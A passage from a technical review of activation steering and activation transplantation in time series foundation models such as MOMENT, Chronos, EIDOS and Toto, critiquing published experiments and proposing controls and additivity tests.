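The first term is a general signal of periodicity, and the second is the stored waveform. The second term must be present somewhere in MOMENT, because the model has to reconstruct the wave's values from its final hidden states. The open question is whether p exists and whether it affects the output.

If the waves had random phases, taking their mean or median would remove the waveform. For example, at a token 30° into the cycle, waves with phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° have values of 0.5, 0.87, −0.5 and −0.87, which add up to zero. The same happens at every token because sin(θ + φ) averages to zero over a full circle of phases φ. The median is also zero because positive and negative values are equally common, so either way only p remains in the matrix. A medoid would keep the waveform because it comes from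 one particular wave.

The deciding experiment is therefore to build the matrix from means or medians of waves with random phases and use it to steer flat series. If the output still gains a cycle, the model has a general direction for periodicity that affects what it generates. If the output stays flat while the original matrix works, the original effect came from the stored waveform. Even then, the model might have a general concept of periodicity but represent it along a curve, which averaging can collapse. The experiment also needs several steering strengths, since p may be much shorter than the full vector.

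Steering a series that already has a 40-step cycle would be a useful second test. The existing cycle should get stronger if the matrix encodes a general concept of periodicity, whereas a stored waveform would add a 128-step wave on top of it. An even simpler check in MOMENT is to shift the matrix's rows by eight tokens. Eight tokens cover 64 steps, or half of the 128-step wave, so a stored waveform should come out upside down.

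The closest existing evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who used sine waves with frequencies between 1 and 5 and produced coherent oscillations in EIDOS with a single vector. One vector cannot store a different value for each token, but it could contain a stretch of waveform because EIDOS trains its hidden states to predict a summary of a 64-step segment.

Wiliński and colleagues have released their code on GitHub as *Representations in Time Series Foundation Models*, under the account moment-timeseries-foundation-model. It includes a steering library, a script that runs the steering experiments and a folder of configuration files, which should make the random-phase experiment fairly easy to run. The README has no explanation of how the generator sets the phase, so the first step is to check whether the code follows the published formula or already varies each wave's starting point.

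## Experiments that turn flat series into trends and cycles

In the best-known steering experiments, Wiliński and colleagues gave MOMENT and Chronos constant series. While the models ran, they added one of three matrices to push the hidden states toward those of sine waves, rising lines or falling lines. In each case, MOMENT's reconstruction of the input and Chronos's forecast of later values took the intended shape.

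The evidence is a set of plots comparing the model's outputs with and without steering on the same input. The unsteered outputs show that the model would not have produced a wave or a slope anyway, but the plots do not show whether another vector of the same size would have worked as well. Wiliński and colleagues do not report the slope or period of the steered outputs, so the plots show only that the change has the right general shape.

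The plotted lines are moving averages, which can hide faults. Averaging over w steps multiplies the height of a wave with period P by

sin(πw/P) / (w sin(π/P))

Smoothing with w = 16, for example, keeps 97% of the height of a 128-step wave but removes an 8-step ripple. MOMENT's output head produces 8 values at a time, so a poor fit between neighbouring patches would cause jumps every 8 steps, and smoothing blurs these jumps. In Chronos, smoothing also hides some of the randomness from sampling.

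Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiments with different random seeds. The repeats add little information about MOMENT, because in the published settings the seed changes only levels and slopes, which normalisation removes, so every seed should give practically the same run. They are more informative for Chronos, because a new level can change its tokens and each forecast is a random sample.

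The team also examined the models' internal vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In a plot of the top two directions, the steered flat series moved close to the sine, rising or falling series. This follows mostly from the arithmetic of steering. For example, a flat series starts near the flat median, and steering adds the sine median minus the flat median, so the result lands near the sine median even if the change has no effect on the rest of the model.

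The PCA plots also don't show whether steering succeeded. Wiliński and colleagues note that when λ is so large that the output becomes meaningless, the steered series still appear as points further along the same direction.

### The scale of MOMENT's output

MOMENT multiplies its output for a constant series by 0.00001. If steering produced the full source pattern in normalised units, the output would be either a wave of amplitude √2 or a line climbing from −1.73 to 1.73. The table shows how large each would be in the original units.

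| Input series | Multiplier | Height of the steered wave | Total climb of the steered line |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly constant | 0.00001 | 0.000014 | 0.000035 |
| constant plus noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| constant plus noise with standard deviation 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

On a series with a constant level of 20, the steered wave would therefore move between about 19.99999 and 20.00001, so the output is still flat for practical purposes. Single-precision numbers near 20 are about 0.000002 apart, so the wave would cover only about 15 distinct values.

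If such a wave is clearly visible in a plot, the plot must therefore use normalised units or a greatly stretched vertical axis, or the input must not be exactly constant. The wave's period, phase and shape are better measures of how well steering worked than its height, because multiplying the output by a constant does not change them.

Chronos avoids this problem unless the flat series is at zero. On a flat series at 20, for example, a steered wave of height 0.5 in scaled units becomes 10 units tall. The Chronos plots are therefore better evidence that steering can visibly change a flat series in its original units.

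### Heartbeats that change class

Wiliński and colleagues also tried steering on ECG5000, a dataset of electrocardiogram readings labelled normal or abnormal. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier, to tell the two classes apart using MOMENT. They computed steering matrices from the median hidden states of each class and steered 30 heartbeats that the SVM had correctly classified as normal. After steering, the SVM classified all 30 as abnormal.

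The meaning of this result depends on the SVM's input. The input could have been the steered hidden states themselves, or MOMENT could have decoded those states into a new heartbeat, which an unsteered copy of MOMENT then encoded for the SVM. The first is much more likely, because Wiliński and colleagues describe no such decoding and re-encoding. In MOMENT's standard classification set-up, which Goswami and colleagues used on 91 datasets, the SVM also takes the model's hidden vectors as input.

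If so, the reversal was almost guaranteed. A linear SVM gives each hidden state h a score w·h + c and classifies it by the sign of the score. Adding the class difference d with strength λ changes the score to

w·h + c + λ(w·d)

Suppose normal heartbeats score between −3 and −1, with a median of −2, and abnormal ones score around 2. Adding the class difference then raises the normal heartbeats' scores by about 4 points, to between 1 and 3, so the SVM classifies them all as abnormal. The more cleanly the SVM separates the classes, the more certain this result becomes. It can happen even if MOMENT cannot produce an abnormal heartbeat.

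Steering at every layer makes the test slightly more demanding, because later layers could undo earlier additions. However, the addition at the final layer could change the class by itself. Leaving the last few layers unsteered would show whether the earlier additions persist.

Re-encoding the output would be a stronger test, because if the SVM's classification still changed, the decoded heartbeat itself would have to contain features that MOMENT associates with abnormal readings. Those features might be too small for a person to notice, so the next step would be to show the decoded heartbeats to a cardiologist or test them with a classifier trained on the raw readings.

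The count of 30 covers only the change from normal to abnormal heartbeats, although the PCA plot shows movement in both directions. Abnormal heartbeats can differ from normal ones in many ways, so the SVM might classify almost any large disturbance as abnormal. Steering with random vectors of the same size would test this. Turning abnormal heartbeats into normal ones would be a stricter test, since a random disturbance is unlikely to make a heartbeat look healthy.

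The ECG test has one advantage over the synthetic experiments. Real heartbeats still differ from one another after normalisation, so adding the class difference to one heartbeat does not simply reproduce the hidden state of another series.

### Probing EIDOS

Zhou and colleagues steered forecasts in three models, including EIDOS, which they designed to have more orderly hidden states. The version they steered has 6 layers and 12.7 million parameters. Each value in the history is a token, and an output head predicts nine quantiles for each of the next 64 values from the final hidden state at the last time step.

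During training, EIDOS has to do more than predict values. A small side network summarises the next 64 values as a target vector, and the transformer's hidden state must point in the same direction as the target:

latent loss = −cos(target, predicted hidden state)

A second additional objective requires that a frozen copy of the output head be able to recover the 64 values from the target vector. This requirement keeps the targets from collapsing into nearly constant vectors, which would be easy to predict but contain no information.

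Before steering, Zhou and colleagues measured how well each layer separates series with different properties. For trend they used 1,000 pairs of rising and falling lines with slopes between 0.5 and 2, and for periodicity 1,000 pairs of sine waves and white noise. Each series had 512 values and included a little Gaussian noise. The researchers took the hidden states at the last time step and computed

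LDR = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (σ₁² + σ₀² + 0.000001)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean vectors of the two classes, and each σ² is the variance summed over all dimensions of the hidden state. This version of the ratio uses the true classes and needs no probe.

In EIDOS, the ratio for trend rose sharply at the last layer. In Chronos-2, it reached a similar value only at the last of the twelve layers, and in Moirai 2 it stayed low. The results for periodicity were similar.

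A linear probe can work even when the ratio is low. Suppose two classes differ on average by 3 in only one of the 384 numbers in a hidden state, and every number has a variance of 0.1 within each class. For that number alone the ratio is 9/0.2 = 45, so the classes are easy to tell apart. For the whole vector it is 9/76.8, or about 0.12, because the other 383 numbers add variance but no separation. Moirai 2 could therefore contain a usable trend direction despite its low ratio.

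The tasks are also easier than they sound. After normalisation, a rising line ends near its highest value and a falling line near its lowest, so the last value alone is almost enough to tell them apart. Sine waves differ from white noise in smoothness as well as periodicity. Comparing sine waves with random walks, which change gradually but have no regular cycle, would better test whether the model represents periodicity.

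### Steering EIDOS

To find a trend direction for steering, Zhou and colleagues compared ramps with flat lines, not rising lines with falling ones. For periodicity, they again compared sine waves with white noise. They added each direction v to the final layer's hidden states h using the earlier rule, h′ = h + αEv, where E is the average length of those states. For example, with h = (8, 6), E = 10 and v = (0, 1), an α of 0.2 gives (8, 8) and an α of 0.5 gives (8, 11). If v is at right angles to a hidden state of average length, these values of α turn the state by about 11 and 27 degrees.

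In EIDOS, the trend direction turned a flat forecast into a steady climb, and the periodicity direction produced regular oscillations. The effect grew smoothly with α. Forecasts from Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 stayed almost flat, even though both models are more accurate than EIDOS on GIFT-Eval. The last row of the table shows the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for probabilistic forecasts, relative to a simple forecast that repeats the last season.

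| | EIDOS | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 12.7 | 119.5 | 11.4 |
| Separation of rising and falling trends | strong at the last of 6 layers | similar after 12 layers | weak |
| Forecast after steering | climbs or oscillates | almost flat | almost flat |
| Relative CRPS (lower is better) | 0.547 | 0.481 | 0.515 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the features inside Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 are only weakly connected to the patterns in their forecasts. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues, who measured a nearly correct response to slope in Chronos-2. Chronos-2 clearly uses slope, so the steering vector may have missed the part of the computation that carries it.

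One possible reason is the choice of token. Some models read the forecast from separate tokens that stand for future patches. In such a model, changing only the last history token after the final layer would have no effect, because no attention layer remains to pass the change to the future tokens.

The scaling rule may be another reason. It makes the additions equally long across models relative to the hidden states, but not relative to the distance between the classes. If the classes lie 0.1E apart in one model and E apart in another, α = 0.2 moves the hidden states by twice the distance between the classes in the first model and by a fifth of it in the second.

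EIDOS's response to steering is partly a result of its design. Steering changes the state that the head reads, and the model is trained so that this state points toward a summary of the next 64 values. Adding the difference between ramps and flat lines to this state is close to adding a description of a ramp, which the head converts into numbers. The transformer layers don't process the addition during the first step.

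Zhou and colleagues steer only the first step of generation, which produces the first 64 values. For longer forecasts, EIDOS uses those values as part of its history and generates the rest without steering. A pattern that persists beyond the first 64 values therefore shows that EIDOS can continue a ramp or a wave, as forecasting models normally do.

The period of the steered oscillation would help separate these effects. The source waves have frequencies from 1 to 5. If these are cycles per 512-step series, the periods range from about 102 to 512 steps, and the first 64 values cover at most five eighths of a cycle. In that case, an oscillation with a source wave's period could complete a cycle only in the later, unsteered steps. An oscillation that completed a cycle within the first 64 values would be faster than any source wave, so the vector would not simply be reproducing its source.

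Zhou and colleagues also steered EIDOS on real data. They added a trend to weather measurements from the Jena Weather dataset and periodicity to solar power measurements from the Solar dataset. They describe the changes as meaningful and interpretable, but do not measure them.

Periodicity steering is hard to judge on the Solar series because solar power already follows a daily cycle. Steering could strengthen that cycle, shift it or add a second one with a different period. Only a stronger daily cycle would suggest that the vector acts on periodicity in general. Measuring the strength of the daily cycle before and after steering would distinguish these outcomes. The real-data tests did not include Chronos-2 or Moirai 2, so they cannot show whether EIDOS is easier to steer than other models on real series.

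### What counts as new behaviour

Wiliński and colleagues write that steering can "introduce new features" into a model's output. This could mean at least three things, and the experiments support some of them better than others.

| Reading | Evidence so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The output contains a pattern that is absent from the input | good: steered and unsteered plots differ in MOMENT, Chronos and EIDOS | similar patterns in unsteered runs |
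| The model uses its own concept of a trend or cycle | weak: no experiment isolates the concept from the source pattern | no cycle when the matrix comes from waves with random phases |
| The model decodes the added vector into its source pattern | strong for MOMENT with the published settings, plausible for EIDOS | a period or phase that differs from the source |

The plots can be accurate in showing a wave that was absent from the flat input, even if the model decodes that wave directly from the steering vector and steering never engages a general concept of periodicity. Chronos is harder to classify because, at λ = 0.1, no single addition turns the hidden states of a flat series into those of a wave, although additions at many layers could together come close.

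The experiments show no behaviour that is new to the models. MOMENT reconstructs a wave whenever it receives one, and Chronos can continue sine waves without steering. Steering makes the models produce these outputs from inputs that would not normally lead to them. Exponential growth would be a harder test for Chronos, which has difficulty continuing it. If steering made Chronos accurately forecast exponential growth from a history that already contained it, steering would have added an ability that the model lacks without it.

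Wiliński and colleagues suggest that steering could help models that had little exposure to a concept in training. But the steering matrix comes from the model's own hidden states for examples of that concept. If the model barely distinguishes those examples from other series, the difference between their hidden states contains little useful information. Steering seems more promising where a model represents a property clearly but uses it poorly, as several models do with slope.

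The simplest way to learn more from the existing experiments is to fit a wave plus a trend to each steered output and compare the fitted values with the intended ones. For the cycle in MOMENT, the intended values are a period of 128 steps, a phase of 0 and a normalised amplitude of √2. For the rising trend, the intended normalised slope is about 0.0068 per step. Repeating the experiment with source waves with periods of 64 and 90 steps would show whether a user can choose the period, even if the mechanism is simple decoding.

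Random vectors used as a control should match the steering vectors in length at every layer and token. This control matters more for EIDOS than for the MOMENT cycle. A random vector is unlikely to produce a clean 128-step wave in MOMENT, but the EIDOS head has learned to output plausible continuations and might turn many different vectors into smooth slopes. If 100 random directions produced slopes as steep as the trend direction does, the climb would not be specific to that direction.

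A better control for MOMENT is to shuffle the rows of the steering matrix across tokens. This keeps the magnitude of every vector but should break up any waveform stored in the matrix.

The results also need to be compared with the much simpler method of adding the wave or line directly to the model's output. On a flat series, this gives the user exact control over slope, period and height. Steering would have an advantage only if the model adapted the added pattern to the rest of the series, for example by widening its uncertainty or fitting the new cycle to an existing one. A flat series has almost nothing to adapt to, so this advantage can only be tested on series that already have some structure.

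## Adding a trend and a cycle together

Many real series contain both a trend and a cycle. Electricity demand, for example, can rise over the years while repeating a daily pattern. To add both to a flat series, Wiliński and colleagues combine the steering matrix for a sine wave with the one for a rising line.

### Mixing two matrices

A mixing weight β between 0 and 1 sets the share of each matrix. Wiliński and colleagues print no formula for the mix, but their settings imply a weighted average:

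S_mix = (1 − β) S_cycle + β S_trend

The model then adds λS_mix in the usual way. With this formula, β = 0 gives a cycle, β = 1 gives a rising trend and β = 0.5 gives both. The paper's captions are inconsistent about this. In one, the output changes from sine to trend as β rises, as here, but in another, β = 0 gives the trend and β = 1 gives the sine. Anyone reusing the method should check the direction in the code.

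In the toy model from the single-concept case, the flat state is (1, 0) and S_cycle is (0, 2). Suppose rising series have a median state of (4, 0), so S_trend = (3, 0). Steering the flat state then gives:

| β | λ | Added vector | Steered state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| 0.5 | 1 | (1.5, 1) | (2.5, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (3, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 0.5 | 2 | (3, 2) | (4, 2) |

With λ = 1, the equal mix (β = 0.5) moves the state only halfway toward each concept. If the output responds in proportion, the wave is half as tall as with β = 0, and the line is half as steep as with β = 1. Both would need λ = 2 to reach full size, which is the upper limit that Wiliński and colleagues recommend. For Chronos, the equivalent change is to raise λ from about 0.1 to 0.2.

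The limit may be less of a problem than it looks. If the two steering vectors have the same length and are at right angles, their full sum is only √2 (about 1.4) times as long as either one. The sum is twice as long only if the vectors point the same way.

Research on language models suggests some caution about scaling vectors up. *TARDIS* (2025) describes steering a model toward the language of a different time period. A fraction of a vector spanning several periods gave an intermediate improvement. Multiplying a one-period vector to reach a more distant period sometimes worked better than the exact vector for that period, but occasionally made performance collapse.

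Wiliński and colleagues report that at β = 0.5, the outputs of both MOMENT and Chronos combine a rising trend with a sine wave. This is a somewhat better test than steering with one matrix, because in MOMENT a single matrix at λ = 1 can replace the flat series' first-layer state with that of a real wave, whereas the equal mix produces the midpoint between a wave's state and a line's state.

The plots do not show whether the model does anything more than average the two patterns. To find out, a researcher could average the outputs for β = 0 and β = 1 and compare the result with the output for β = 0.5. If they match, mixing the matrices has no advantage over mixing the outputs.

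### What additivity requires

Mixing works as intended only if the model represents a rising wave roughly as the sum of a rise and a wave. Let d be a series' displacement, meaning its hidden state minus the hidden state of a flat series at the same layer and token. Additivity then requires

d(trend + cycle) ≈ d(trend) + d(cycle)

The common baseline matters. Adding the raw hidden states would count everything that they share with a flat series twice.

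Waves and rising lines can also share features that flat series lack, so subtracting a flat series does not remove all the overlap. Suppose a third number in the toy model is 0 for a flat series and 1 for any series that varies. This number is 1 for the wave, the line and the rising wave, but adding the displacements for the wave and the line gives 2. An equal mix with λ = 1 gets this number right but halves the wave and the line. With λ = 2, the wave and the line are right, but the shared number is 2 instead of 1.

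The rising sine waves in Wiliński and colleagues' synthetic data offer a way around this problem. Subtracting the flat median from the median for these waves would give a single matrix for both concepts. Comparing this matrix with S_cycle + S_trend would also test additivity directly.

In MOMENT, even a perfectly linear network would fail the simple version of the test, because normalisation is not linear. On a trend of 0.75 per step, the 50-unit wave shrinks from a normalised height of 1.41 to 0.46, while the line's total climb hardly changes, at 3.50 instead of 3.46. A linear network would therefore give

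d(trend + cycle) ≈ 1.01 d(trend) + 0.32 d(cycle)

The mix would need β of about 0.76 and λ of about 1.33 to reproduce that series. An equal mix at any strength would make the wave too tall relative to the trend. A fair test of additivity should therefore fit the two weights instead of fixing both at 1.

Another approach is to set a hidden state's position along a direction instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes such a rule for language models. It chooses a target t between two class means and moves the hidden state x along the unit direction u by

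u · (t − x)

Suppose a series in the toy model already has 0.5 on the cycle coordinate and the target is 2. A fixed push of 2 takes it to 2.5, while the rule adds only the 1.5 needed to reach the target. Applying the rule again adds nothing, so the rule should also reduce the overshoot that builds up when a researcher steers every layer. In the language-model tests, the rule steered about as well as fixed pushes. With two concepts, however, setting one leaves the other unchanged only if their directions are at right angles.

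### Adding concept vectors in Chronos

Pandey and colleagues tested a version of additivity without steering. They ran series with one concept, series with another and series with both through the model, and checked whether the vectors for the two single concepts added up to the vector for both. They measured how closely the sum matched the combined vector using cosine similarity, which compares their directions, and relative distance, which measures the gap between them.

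In Chronos, the cosine was close to 1 at most layers for most pairs of concepts. It was lower in the first and last layers, especially for series of 32 to 128 steps, and more consistently high at 256 steps. The main exception was a sum of sine waves combined with a level shift, which had a much larger relative distance than other pairs. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to a non-linear interaction between a repeating pattern and an abrupt jump.

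Scale could also explain the exception. By default, they standardise the sine series but not the level shifts, because the size of the jump is the concept. If they combined the two without standardising both, a large jump would dominate the combined series, and Chronos would shrink the waves further when it divided the series by its mean absolute value. Repeating the test with jumps of several sizes would distinguish between the two explanations.

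The high cosines are weaker evidence than they appear, because Pandey and colleagues did not subtract a baseline. Suppose every hidden state contains a large shared component B = (10, 0, 0), a trend adds (0, 1, 0), and a cycle adds (0, 0, 1). The raw vectors for trend and cycle are then (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and their sum is (20, 1, 1). The table compares this sum with three possible states for a series that contains both concepts.

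| State of the mixed series | Cosine with the raw sum | Cosine after subtracting B |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 1): both concepts present | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| (10, 0, 1): trend missing | 0.998 | 0.71 |
| (10, −1, −1): both reversed | 0.978 | −1.00 |

A raw cosine near 1 therefore does not show that the model has combined the concepts. The cosine could be that high even if the mixture's state had moved in the wrong direction. Whether Chronos has a shared component this large is unknown, but anyone with the hidden states could check by subtracting the state of a flat series or the average over all series.

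If relative distance is the length of the gap divided by the length of the mixed series' vector, even the perfectly additive case in the first row has a relative distance of 0.99, because the raw sum contains B twice. Distances well below 0.99 would suggest that the shared component is small and that the high cosines reflect real additivity.

### Probes on mixed series

A second experiment gave conflicting evidence. Pandey and colleagues trained linear probes on single concepts, froze them and applied them to mixtures. For example, a probe that had learned to predict slope from plain trends had to predict it from trends with added waves. They report that the probes became less accurate and describe this as interference between concepts, but they don't say how much accuracy fell.

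The two results are compatible. Cosine similarity compares the overall directions of two vectors, which a shared component can dominate, while a probe depends on small differences between vectors. A probe can therefore fail even when the displacements add exactly. Suppose a probe reads slope from one number in the hidden state that rises by 1 for a slope of 1. If a cycle raises the same number by 0.5, the probe predicts a slope of 1.5 for a mixture of that cycle and a trend of slope 1.

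Trend and cycle overlap in this way even before they enter a model. A sine wave with phase 0 peaks in the first half of each cycle and dips in the second, so a straight line fitted to it slopes slightly downward. For the normalised wave in Wiliński and colleagues' settings, the fitted slope is about −0.0013 per step, compared with 0.0068 for the normalised rising line. Adding the full wave to the full line therefore lowers the fitted slope by about a fifth. Fitting the line and the wave together avoids this error.

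Standardisation can mislead a slope probe much more if the probe relies on how clearly the line stands out from noise. For example, a line with a slope of 0.1 over 100 steps, with noise of standard deviation 1, accounts for 89% of the variance. Adding a wave with the same variance as the whole noisy line halves this share to 45%. Without a wave, a line with a slope of about 0.03 would have the same share, so a probe that relied on this share would underestimate the slope by more than two thirds.

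The way Pandey and colleagues build mixtures also affects the result. Some of their mixtures are sums, but others switch from the first concept to the second and back, with the second filling 40% of the series on average. A probe trained on uninterrupted trends would have trouble with a trend that disappears for that long, even if the model represented both concepts correctly.

Training new probes on the mixtures would help explain the loss. If the new probes recovered the slope accurately, the information would still be present and only the old probe's weights would be wrong. If they failed too, the concepts would interfere more seriously, at least for linear methods.

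Either kind of interference affects steering. For example, if the cycle matrix also moves hidden states along the trend direction, adding a cycle changes the slope. A researcher could test for this by adding the cycle matrix to the hidden states of rising series and checking whether the slope changes.

*TimeSAE* applies a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few learned features, to MOMENT-Large. It describes some of these features as "orthogonal control knobs" with predictable effects. Steering matrices can still interfere with each other, because a class difference usually combines many features, and two class differences can overlap even when the features themselves do not.

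### Cycles that grow with the trend

In many series, the cycle grows as the level rises. A shop whose sales vary by 20% over the year has a larger seasonal swing once its average sales have doubled. Forecasters call this multiplicative seasonality, and a simple formula for it is

y(t) = (b + mt)(1 + k sin(2πt/P))

where k is the size of the swing relative to the level. Multiplying out the brackets gives

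y(t) = b + mt + kb sin(2πt/P) + kmt sin(2πt/P)

The first three terms are a level, a line and a wave of constant height, which an additive mix can produce. The last term is a wave that grows with time. No choice of β or λ produces this growing wave if the output is a weighted sum of the two original patterns.

For example, if average sales rise from 100 to 200 and k = 0.2, the swing grows from 20 to 40 above and below the average. A constant wave fits best with a swing of about 30, which is 10 too large at the start and 10 too small at the end.

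Wiliński and colleagues build their synthetic series by adding a line and a wave, and Pandey and colleagues' mixtures contain no products. Neither study tests multiplicative seasonality, in which the trend and cycle are multiplied, so even perfect additivity in both would leave that case open.

There are at least three ways to attempt it:

- A researcher could build a third steering matrix from growing waves.
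- In MOMENT, where each token has its own steering vector, the researcher could multiply the rows of the cycle matrix by factors that rise from about 0.67 to 1.33. If each patch responds in proportion, the wave would grow from 20 to 40 in the sales example.
- For positive series, the researcher could take logarithms first, which turns the product into a sum, and convert the output back afterwards.

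The model might also produce a growing wave without any of these changes. Its layers are non-linear, and a model trained on many series with multiplicative seasonality could have learned that cycles often grow with the level. To test this, a researcher could steer a rising series with the ordinary cycle matrix and fit the four terms of the formula to the output. If a clear t sin(2πt/P) term appeared there but not when the same matrix was used to steer a flat series, that would show that the model had adapted the cycle to the trend.

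## Transplanting activation statistics from one period to another

Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *time2time*, edit hidden states in a way that depends on the series, whereas a steering matrix adds the same vectors to every series. Their method, activation transplantation, takes the average and spread of one series' hidden states and imposes them on another's while the model runs. They used it to shift stock market forecasts from calm to crash and vice versa, and concluded that time series foundation models represent the concept of a market crash.

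### The procedure

The method needs a target, whose forecast the researcher wants to change, and a source, which supplies the statistics. At one chosen layer, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the source through the model. For each number in the hidden state, calculate the mean and standard deviation over all tokens.
2. Run the target up to the same layer and calculate its means and standard deviations in the same way.
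3. Standardise the target's hidden states by subtracting the target's means and dividing by its standard deviations.
4. Multiply the result by the source's standard deviations and add the source's means.
5. Let the remaining layers continue from the edited states.

For the hidden state h(t) at token t, the whole edit is

h′(t) = σ_source (h(t) − μ_target) / (σ_target + ε) + μ_source

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one number in the target's hidden state takes the values 0, 6, 6 and 8 over four tokens, so its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 3. In the source, the same number has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 6.

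| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| After adding a fixed 15 | 15 | 21 | 21 | 23 |
| After transplantation | 10 | 22 | 22 | 26 |

Both edits raise the mean to 20, but transplantation also doubles the gaps between tokens. If the source and target had equal standard deviations, transplantation would only add the difference between their means.

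Transplantation applies the same scaling and shift at every token, so unlike a matrix with one row per token, it can't write a waveform into the hidden states. With enough tokens, any pattern over time must already be in the target. The formula has no parameter for steering strength, although a researcher could weaken the edit by averaging h and h′. Image researchers use the same formula, called adaptive instance normalisation, to redraw one picture in the style of another.

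### Calm markets and crashes

Sanyal and colleagues used daily closing values of the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. They filled weekends and holidays with the previous value, so each window of 128 steps covers about four months. The last column of the table shows what the index did.

| Window | Label | Dates | Index over the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | calm | 12 March to 18 July | rose |
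| 2017 | calm | 12 January to 20 May | rose |
| 2019 | calm | 1 June to 7 October | rose |
| 2000 | crash | 31 August to 6 January 2001 | fell by more than 40% |
| 2008 | crash | 25 July to 30 November | fell by more than a third |
| 2020 | crash | 30 January to 6 June | fell, then recovered to above its starting level |

Sanyal and colleagues intervened at layer 8 in both Toto and Chronos. Transplanting statistics from a crash turned forecasts for calm periods sharply downward, and transplanting statistics from a calm period made forecasts for crash periods more stable. The changes were similar in size in the two models. They present the results only as plots of median forecasts and prediction intervals, and do not report how many points or percent the forecasts moved.

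They also transplanted activation statistics from the 2008 crash into the calm period of 2017 in four versions of Chronos, with 8 million to 710 million parameters, and described the effect as consistent across sizes. The layer must have differed for at least the smallest version, because according to Amazon's *chronos-t5-mini* page, that version is based on t5-efficient-tiny, which has only four encoder and four decoder layers.

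### What two patches leave of the target

The formula creates a problem for the Toto experiments on real data. Toto 1.0 reads 64 values per patch, so a 128-day window gives it only two tokens. Sanyal and colleagues chose this length so that the window would fill exactly two patches.

Let one number in the target's hidden state be a₁ in the first patch and a₂ in the second. Its mean is (a₁ + a₂)/2 and its standard deviation is |a₁ − a₂|/2. Standardising the first value gives

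(a₁ − mean) / (standard deviation) = (a₁ − a₂) / |a₁ − a₂|

This is +1 if a₁ is larger and −1 if a₂ is larger. The second value always gets the opposite sign. (The tiny ε matters only if a₁ and a₂ are almost equal.)

Now let the source's values be b₁ and b₂. Their mean is the midpoint between them, and their standard deviation is half the gap. Adding and subtracting half the gap from the midpoint gives b₁ and b₂ again. The edited target therefore contains exactly the source's two values, either in the original order or swapped. For a source with the values 10 and 4:

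| Target's two values | After standardising | After transplantation |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | +1, −1 | 10, 4 |
| 3, 7 | −1, +1 | 4, 10 |
| 3, 7,000 | −1, +1 | 4, 10 |

The result is the same if the code calculates standard deviations by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, because the extra factor cancels.

Toto's hidden states each contain 768 numbers. For each number, the transplant preserves only whether it rose or fell between the target's two patches, and discards everything else that the first eight layers computed from the calm market. The target also affects the final conversion to index points, because Toto uses the target's own running mean and standard deviation there.

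If no values swap, the later layers receive exactly the hidden states of the crash period, and the output is Toto's ordinary forecast for the crash, rescaled to the calm period. If some values swap, the last patch, from which Toto predicts the next 64 days, contains a mixture of the crash's two patches. Swaps are likely when the source fell and the target rose, since many hidden values may then move in opposite directions.

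Very little of the calm market is left after the transplant, so a downturn in these plots is weak evidence that the statistics of a crash can redirect a forecast based on a calm market. A simple check would be to run the crash window through unedited Toto, convert the output with the calm period's mean and standard deviation, and plot it beside the transplanted forecast. The derivation covers only the first 64 forecast days. After that, Toto's own output becomes a third patch, and the result depends on how the code repeats the edit.

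None of this applies to Chronos, which reads every value as a separate token. It also adds an end-of-series token, as Ansari and colleagues describe, so 128 days become 129 tokens. Standardising fixes the mean and standard deviation of each hidden number, but 127 of its 129 values can still vary independently. Most of the calm period's pattern over time therefore survives, so the Chronos plots are better evidence for transplantation than the Toto plots.

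Longer windows or smaller patches also reduce the problem in Toto. With four patches, two of every four values can vary independently. A 256-step window gives Toto 1.0 four patches. Khwaja and colleagues halved the patch size for Toto 2.0, so a 128-day window would also give it four.

### The synthetic severity test

Sanyal and colleagues used 256-step windows to test whether Toto represents the severity of a crash. They generated artificial prices with a jump-diffusion process, a standard model in finance. Each day, the logarithm of the price changes by a steady drift, a random fluctuation and, occasionally, a sudden jump:

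X(t + 1) = X(t) + (μ − σ²/2) + σ × noise + jumps

Calm series have a small upward drift, little noise and no jumps. In crash series, a severity setting s makes the drift more negative, the noise larger, and the jumps larger and more frequent. The table shows what the published parameters imply for a typical series. The last column is the expected change in log price divided by the noise that accumulates over the window.

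| Series | Typical change over 256 steps | Standard deviation of daily changes | Change relative to accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm | +5% | 0.30% | 1.0 |
| crash, s = 0.2 | −5% | 0.17% | 1.9 |
| crash, s = 1.0 | −37% | 0.94% | 3.1 |
| crash, s = 2.0 | −77% | 2.09% | 4.4 |

Transplanting statistics from these crashes into a calm series produced a mild downturn at s = 0.2 and progressively steeper ones at 1.0 and 2.0. The prediction intervals also widened as severity increased. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that Toto represents crashes on a continuous scale and that its forecasts correctly become less certain for more extreme ones.

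The graded response is clear, but the severity setting changes drift, noise and jumps together, so the experiment can't separate their effects on Toto's forecast. The series with s = 0.2 still lowers the forecast, although it loses only about 5% over 256 steps and is less volatile than the calm series, so a downward drift seems to be enough.

The wider intervals could simply reflect volatility. Daily changes are about twelve times as large at s = 2.0 as at s = 0.2, and a forecaster should give wider intervals for a more volatile series. Toto's normalisation removes much of this difference in scale, but severe crashes still differ in how clearly the decline stands out from the noise. Extreme statistics might also make the forecast less certain by pushing the hidden states outside their usual range.

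A researcher could separate these explanations by changing one parameter at a time, for example by making the drift steeper while holding the noise and jumps constant, then increasing the noise while holding the drift constant. If only drift controlled the slope of the forecast and only noise controlled the width of its intervals, Toto could produce these forecasts without a single severity scale.

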